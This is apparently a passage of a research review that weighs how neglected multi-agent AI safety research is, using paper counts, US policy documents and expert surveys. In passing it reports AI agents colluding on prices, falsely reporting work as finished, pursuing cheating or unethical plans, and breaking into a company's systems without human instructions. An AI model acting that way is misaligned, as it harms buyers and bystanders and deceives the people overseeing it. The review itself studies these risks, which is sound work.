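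Some paper counts measure something narrower than the amount of research. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) examined papers that connect AI safety with AI ethics, two fields that often work separately. The rarest theme, "Individual safety does not establish collective safety", covers collusion, correlated failures and poor coordination. Only six papers discussed it across the two fields. This shows that work on multi-agent risks rarely connects the two fields, but each may have published much more on its own.

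### Multi-agent risks in government documents

Other researchers have counted how often laws and policies mention these risks. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 US federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026, including proposals that never became law. It uses scores that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given each document on 24 risks. A risk got the top score only if the document set out clear measures against it, usually in at least a paragraph.

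| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against people's | 38 | 10 |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |

Only 1.3% of the documents mention multi-agent risks. But only 5.6% mention AI that pursues its own goals, the closest match to single-agent misalignment. By comparison, nearly half mention security.

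Hung and colleagues suggest that multi-agent risks get little coverage because they are new and highly technical, and because it is unclear who is accountable when agents cause harm. They stress that a risk with little coverage in these documents isn't necessarily badly governed. The collection mostly leaves out general laws that don't mention AI, which matters a great deal for multi-agent risks. For example, antitrust law applies to companies whose pricing agents collude.

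The count also depends on a model that researchers have hardly tested on this risk. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes how the team chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 by comparing five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. The team then used the model on more than 950 documents. If 1.3% of documents mention multi-agent risks, six picked at random would have only about an 8% chance of including one that does. Such a test therefore provides almost no evidence of whether a model recognises rare risks, though it can show whether the model recognises common ones.

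The true number could be below nine, because the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, found that the language models tended to classify a document as covering a risk when it merely used governance terms. Multi-agent risks are also among the least covered in the initiative's larger collection of about 1,000 documents, but most of those documents come from the United States too. The initiative was still systematically checking the classifications when it published data from March 2026.

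The federal documents all predate the Hugging Face attack, so they can't show whether it changed lawmakers' priorities. Even if lawmakers proposed a response quickly, it could take time to become law. Hung and colleagues found that some documents took more than a year to get from proposal to enactment, and one took 664 days.

These figures measure the attention of US officials, not the amount of research. They are most useful to someone deciding whether to work on policy. For a research funder, they show at most that federal documents seldom include requests for the kind of evidence multi-agent research would provide.

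### Sorting the research by subarea

None of these counts gives separate figures for multi-agent research on coordination, emergent collective behaviour and mixed incentives. The tracker gives one total for multi-agent safety, and the MIT classification groups conflict, collusion, cascading failures and lack of trust as a single risk.

The titles in Arb Research's review allow a rough division. Of the 24 entries on several AI systems, 22 can be sorted as follows:

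| Subarea | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed incentives | 11 | *Moloch's Bargain*, on language models that compete for audiences |
| Emergent collective behaviour | 4 | *Comparing Collective Behavior of LLM and Human Groups* |
| Coordination | 0 | None |
| General, or hard to place | 7 | *Infrastructure for AI Agents* |

A few papers could reasonably go in another category. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* is under mixed incentives here, but it could also count as coordination. Moving one or two papers wouldn't change the order of the categories.

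Researchers have studied coordination, even though the count for it is zero. Cemri and colleagues' classification of team failures and Li and colleagues' hidden-profile experiments both date from 2025, and neither is among the 22. The review defines AI safety as technical work intended to prevent large unintended harm from future AI systems. A study of why coding teams fail may not meet that definition, even if its results are useful for safety.

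### Coordination

Research on coordination is old and spread over many fields. In 1955 the economist Jacob Marschak published a theory of teams, whose members share a goal but have different information. Psychologists have used hidden-profile tasks since the 1980s. Researchers in robotics and multi-agent reinforcement learning have also spent decades studying how machines with a common goal can act together.

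Recent studies of language-model teams mostly measure whether the team completes its task. The results are relevant to safety, but few studies test directly for conduct that a principal would reject, such as falsely reporting that work is finished.

Coordination looks most neglected when only safety papers are counted, and much less neglected when all relevant research is included. Companies that sell agents have more reason to make teams succeed than to publish how often successful teams mislead their users. A separate count of studies that measure such misleading behavior would therefore be more useful to a safety funder than another count of papers on teamwork.

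### Emergent collective behaviour

Physicists, biologists and social scientists have long studied patterns that emerge in groups. In 1971, the economist Thomas Schelling showed that people with only mild preferences about their neighbours can produce a sharply segregated city. Researchers also used naming games to study shared conventions before language models could play them.

Direct tests of language models are much newer. Flint and colleagues published their study of group preferences in 2025, and the studies by De Marzo, Huang, Shen, Vaid and the DeepMind team came out in 2026. A high proportion of this small set is safety research, because Shen, Vaid and the DeepMind team looked for unethical plans or cheating, not just for a drop in performance.

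The older theory doesn't show how a particular model will behave. De Marzo and colleagues used a formula from the physics of magnets but still had to measure each model separately, and those measurements may go out of date when a company releases a new model. A large literature on human crowds or magnets therefore makes the problem less neglected for a theorist than for someone who wants to know whether current agents are safe.

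*Beyond Component Testing* points to another kind of shortage, of methods other than benchmarks (standard tests), which probably affects all three subareas. The review recorded 49 uses of particular methods in its 47 multi-agent papers, and 36 were benchmarks. It found few tools for monitoring agents while they run and no assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. After the Hugging Face attack, a company might need monitoring tools and assurance cases more than another benchmark.

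### Mixed incentives

Mixed incentives probably have the largest relevant literature. Antoine Augustin Cournot published his model of competing sellers in 1838, and economists have studied cartels, bargaining and shared resources extensively since then. Lawyers study which agreements antitrust law forbids, and computer scientists study how programs learn to cooperate with or exploit one another.

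Researchers also began testing language models earlier in this subarea than in the other two. By the end of 2024, they had studied models acting as sellers, companies dividing a market, and users of a shared fish stock. Many of these studies are directly relevant to safety, because higher prices and exhausted resources harm people.

However, academic researchers often test small or cheap models, as in the studies by Lee and by Piche and colleagues. Anthropic could run the same kind of pricing and conflict experiments on its most capable models. Outsiders therefore know less about the strongest agents than the number of papers on mixed incentives suggests.

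A funder interested in collusion should search economics journals before paying for another simple pricing game. The more neglected work is likely to be experiments that use capable models from different companies and measure prices and harm to buyers directly. Such experiments cost more than a theoretical paper, but each would add only one paper to a count.

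## Expert ratings as a measure of neglect

Grant totals and paper counts can't show whether a field has made enough progress. Some researchers have tried to judge this directly by rating research areas or risks. The results depend on exactly what the experts rated and, when few of them took part, on which experts answered.

### Critch's scores for ten research areas

In November 2020, Critch gave ten areas of AI research scores out of ten. He scored how much work in each area would help prevent extinction-level risks from AI, and how neglected the area was in 2015 and 2020. He also forecast its neglect in 2030. The table shows five of the areas:

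| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Preference learning means working out what people want in a form an AI system can act on. Computational social choice uses algorithms to turn many people's preferences into group decisions, as voting rules do. Accountability research makes it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for what their AI systems do.

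Critch defined neglect as how far technical progress fell short of what he thought was needed, and stressed that he wasn't measuring "buzz". A popular field can therefore score high if its hardest problems remain unsolved, so his scores aren't comparable with a topic's share of papers. The scores can also change with the definition of neglect. He gave human-robot interaction a 4 for 2020 because he wanted most AI researchers to move into it, but said he would have given it a 3 if he had considered only the field's size.

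Critch expected multi-agent reinforcement learning to keep growing because agents that train together give one another new problems to learn from. His neglect forecast of 0 means he expected that by 2030 the field would have made all the progress he thought necessary. If that includes training agents to cooperate reliably, the forecast looks optimistic. In Piche and colleagues' 2025 experiments, two of eight training runs designed to produce cooperation still ended in selfish play.

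Critch gave the research a low score for helpfulness because he expected it to mostly help companies deploy large numbers of fast-moving machines that might endanger society. He thought the most useful projects would teach separately trained agents to cooperate when their goals compete, which could prevent conflicts that harm bystanders. But even these could help machines cooperate with one another while excluding people.

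He is judging a field of research here, and he sees the underlying problem very differently. He thinks most of the existential risk from AI over the coming decades and centuries comes from the complex behaviour of multi-agent systems, and from people underestimating it. A funder who looked only at his scores for multi-agent reinforcement learning would misjudge how serious he thinks the problem is.

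Critch preferred research that helps society govern many AI systems. He argued that governments find it hard to demand something of companies until researchers have shown it is possible. This is one reason he scored computational social choice highly, an area in which he includes mechanism design. Mechanism design means choosing rules, such as the fine for overfishing in the fishing game, that lead self-interested participants to produce a good result.

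Critch also worried about harm that several AI systems cause together to people who have no say in how the systems are used. Courts find it easier to punish harm when one party is clearly responsible. He therefore expected research on preventing side effects to remain neglected, and gave it a neglect score of 5 for 2020 and 4 for 2030. At the time, that research mostly concerned accidents caused by a single system.

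All these scores are one person's opinion. Critch called them "entirely subjective" and said he had made almost no attempt to defer to other researchers.

### Hendrycks and Woodside's ratings

Hendrycks and Woodside rated research areas on the three factors in the neglectedness formula, in a forum post that built on a 2021 paper about unsolved safety problems. They used one to three dots for each factor. The table gives four of their ratings as numbers:

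| Research area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Automated moral philosophy | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Machine learning for cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 |

They used "cooperative AI" to mean work on reducing failures of cooperation, including outcomes that are bad for everyone but hard to escape. They considered this work important partly because a group of cooperating AI systems might be able to restrain one that was seeking power.

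Hendrycks and Woodside gave cooperative AI the top rating for neglectedness because few researchers worked on it. They gave the same rating to automated moral philosophy, which they said nobody was working on, so their three-point scale can't distinguish a small field from an empty one. All four areas in the table have the top rating, so a funder can't use these ratings to choose between them.

Critch's score of 4 out of 10 for multi-agent reinforcement learning need not conflict with this, because the two ratings cover different things. Most research on training several agents has nothing to do with safety, so a large field can still contain a small, neglected area of research on preventing failures of cooperation.

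Hendrycks and Woodside shared Critch's concern about collusion. They suggested giving agents traits that help outsiders as well as members of their group, such as a willingness to help strangers. They also recommended work on honesty, since collusion often depends on secrecy and lies. One criticism they listed was that cooperation connects systems more closely, so failures can spread faster.

The tractability rating is probably out of date. The raters gave cooperative AI one dot because meaningful research on several agents making long series of decisions was especially hard at the time. They also thought AI would have to improve before researchers could study how goals become distorted when one agent delegates parts of a task to others. Shen and colleagues have since run experiments on much the same question with teams of language models, and Vaid's experiments on cheating used more than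 20,000 agents.

### A survey of 53 researchers

A larger survey suggests that experts had become more optimistic by early 2025. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on making AI reliable and secure, and 53 of them rated at least one between December 2024 and March 2025.

Respondents chose the categories they knew about and said how far they agreed with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

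- Importance: solving the area's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. The table shows all six areas in their category for multi-agent interactions, with the number of raters in brackets:

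| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Measuring and evaluating groups of agents | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| 8 | Security of multi-agent systems | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| 11 | Safety and emergent abilities | 4.57 (7) | 3.86 (7) | 17.63 |
| 16 | Transparency and communication | 4.00 (5) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 |
| 17 | Collusion and emergent collective behaviour | 4.43 (7) | 3.80 (5) | 16.83 |
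| 18 | Network effects and destabilising dynamics | 4.33 (6) | 3.83 (6) | 16.61 |

The survey's main text gives the tractability of multi-agent security as 4.14, but this must be a mistake. Six whole-number ratings can't average 4.14, and only 4.00 fits the promise score.

These are high scores. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that experts are increasingly worried about multi-agent systems, and recommended funding for multi-agent testbeds. The June 2026 funding call later included testbeds. O'Brien and colleagues also wrote that only one other category had all its areas in the top 30, but their table shows that all five areas on the science of evaluating AI also reached the top 25.

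### How much seven raters can show

With so few raters, one person's scores can move an area several places in the ranking. If one of the seven people who rated multi-agent evaluation had given it one point less for importance, its promise score would have been 17.76 and it would have ranked 10th instead of 7th. If that person had also given it one point less for tractability, it would have ranked 14th. The difference between 7th and 14th place is therefore too small to guide a funder.

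The raters agreed closely in some cases. Four people rated the importance of multi-agent security 5 and three rated it 4, as the average and spread of the ratings show. But seven people who work on similar problems may agree because they share the same assumptions.

O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written papers on the areas in question, and respondents then chose which categories to rate. Specialists may overrate their own subject. If they all did so equally, the ranking would hardly change, but some may do so more than others. Self-interest can't explain all the ratings, because some areas got low scores from people who had chosen to rate them.

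The ranking also leaves out 29 of the 105 areas because they had two or fewer ratings for importance or tractability. All the areas on accountability, fairness, ethics and privacy are missing, so the survey provides no evidence for or against Critch's view that accountability is both helpful and neglected.

### Whether the survey measures neglect

O'Brien and colleagues described multi-agent testbeds and some other work as underfunded relative to the risk, but in their survey they didn't ask how neglected each area was or collect data on current funding.

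The survey's tractability question, about an extra $10 million, covers neglect indirectly. It is close to the product of tractability and neglectedness in the neglectedness formula, which is the share of a problem that an extra dollar would solve. A respondent might agree that the money would help because the problem is easy, or because so few people work on it that $10 million would transform the field. The answers don't separate these reasons, and a funder who multiplied promise by a separate neglect score would count neglect twice.

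The $10 million in the survey question is also for each area, while the June 2026 call offers up to $10 million in total. Split equally among the six multi-agent areas, that would be less than $1.7 million each. The survey doesn't show whether experts would expect significant progress from that amount.

The promise scores are also only a rough guide to value. They come from degrees of agreement, so an area that scores 18 isn't necessarily twice as promising as one that scores 9.

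### Where the category lines fall

The multi-agent category did so well partly because O'Brien and colleagues put some closely related work in a separate category, for cooperative AI and mechanism design:

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | Incentives between agents and automated mechanism design | 3.00 (4) | 3.75 (4) | 11.25 |
| 57 | Human–AI interaction and collaboration | 3.20 (5) | 3.50 (4) | 11.20 |
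| 64 | Mechanism design and multi-agent communication | 2.80 (5) | 3.50 (4) | 9.80 |

The areas ranked 56th and 64th are clearly about several agents. The first includes contracts between agents and methods such as LOLA, which accounts for how other agents learn. The second includes ways for agents to communicate in order to cooperate, which overlaps with the area ranked 16th. Adding these two to the multi-agent category would lower its average promise from about 17.5 to 15.7, and its areas would no longer all be in the top 30.

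These low scores also come from very few people. Even so, if a fifth person had given the area ranked 56th the maximum score for both importance and tractability, it would have risen only to 43rd.

The two mechanism-design areas differ from the multi-agent areas mostly in importance. They scored 3.50 and 3.75 for tractability, not far below the multi-agent areas, but only 2.80 and 3.00 for importance. Their raters seem to have thought that money would bring progress, but doubted that the progress would prevent severe harm.

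This fits a wider pattern in the survey. Nine of the top 15 areas concern evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm, and areas closer to theory tended to rank lower. Detecting collusion came 17th, while designing incentives that might prevent it came 56th.

However, different people may have rated the two categories, since respondents didn't have to compare incentive design with collusion detection. The gap could therefore reflect differences between the raters as well as between the topics.

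### MIT's ranking of risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about risks instead of research. Their study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, was led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland and ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a broad panel that included academics, corporate risk specialists and government policymakers.

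The experts estimated how severe the harm from each of 24 risks would be over five years, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Multi-agent risks were one of the 24, but didn't make the top five:

| Risk | Average severity |
|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 |
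| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 |
| False information | 3.44 |

Multi-agent risks therefore scored no higher than 3.44. Still, the experts' average estimates imply a 5–10% chance of catastrophic harm from these risks by 2030, even assuming that companies and governments take practical, cost-effective precautions. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled forecasters do.

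Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, and between 34 and 163 people rated each one. But all the experts could choose from the full list when naming the three risks that concerned them most, so that question is a better test of how specialists in other fields see multi-agent risks. Multi-agent risks weren't among the five most common choices, which means at most 21.6% of the experts chose them.

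This result is less favourable to multi-agent work than the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, but the two don't contradict each other. A risk can be less severe than others and still be a good target for research if a modest sum would reduce it. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how easy each risk would be to reduce, or how much work people were already doing on it.

The ratings also depend on how the risks are classified, because the 24 risks overlap and agents acting together could cause some of the higher-ranked ones. For example, agents that break into a company's systems without human instructions, as in the Hugging Face attack, could fall under dangerous capabilities. The experts gave their ratings several months before that attack.

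Multi-agent risks also raised a disagreement about responsibility. Saeri and colleagues give the example of whether companies that supply computing power or data should be responsible for harm from multi-agent systems. More evidence about how agents behave can't settle this, because the answer depends on how far along the chain of causes people think blame should extend.

### Ratings for the three subareas

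None of these experts rated coordination, emergent collective behaviour and mixed incentives as three separate subjects. The closest matches are:

| Subarea | Critch, 2020 | Hendrycks and Woodside | O'Brien and colleagues, rank out of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Part of multi-agent reinforcement learning: neglect 4/10 | No separate rating | Transparency and communication: 16th |
| Emergent collective behaviour | No separate score | No separate rating | Emergent abilities: 11th; network effects: 18th |
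| Mixed incentives | Computational social choice: neglect 5/10 | Cooperative AI: highest neglectedness | Detecting collusion: 17th; incentive and mechanism design: 56th and 64th |

Coordination has the least direct evidence. The survey's area on communication includes both agents that have to work together without having met and agents that might mislead each other. Critch's concern about helping companies deploy large groups of machines applies most clearly to coordination, because better teamwork makes such groups more useful.

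The experts come closest to agreeing about emergent collective behaviour. Survey respondents thought it important and fairly tractable, and Critch also considers complex group behaviour a major danger. But only five to seven people rated each area in the survey, and one of the areas combines emergent behaviour with collusion.

The sources disagree most about mixed incentives. Critch, Hendrycks and Woodside, and the survey respondents all took collusion seriously. But Critch thought designing better rules for groups was among the most helpful kinds of research, while the few respondents who rated mechanism design gave it low scores for importance. Part of the reason may be that Critch was thinking about human extinction, while the survey's threshold for harm was 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.

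The respondents also answered before some of the best evidence that rules can change how language-model agents behave came out. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment with fines and Tewolde and colleagues' experiments with contracts and mediation are both from 2026. Given such results, mechanism design might score higher in a repeat survey, especially if the same people rated both collusion detection and incentive design.
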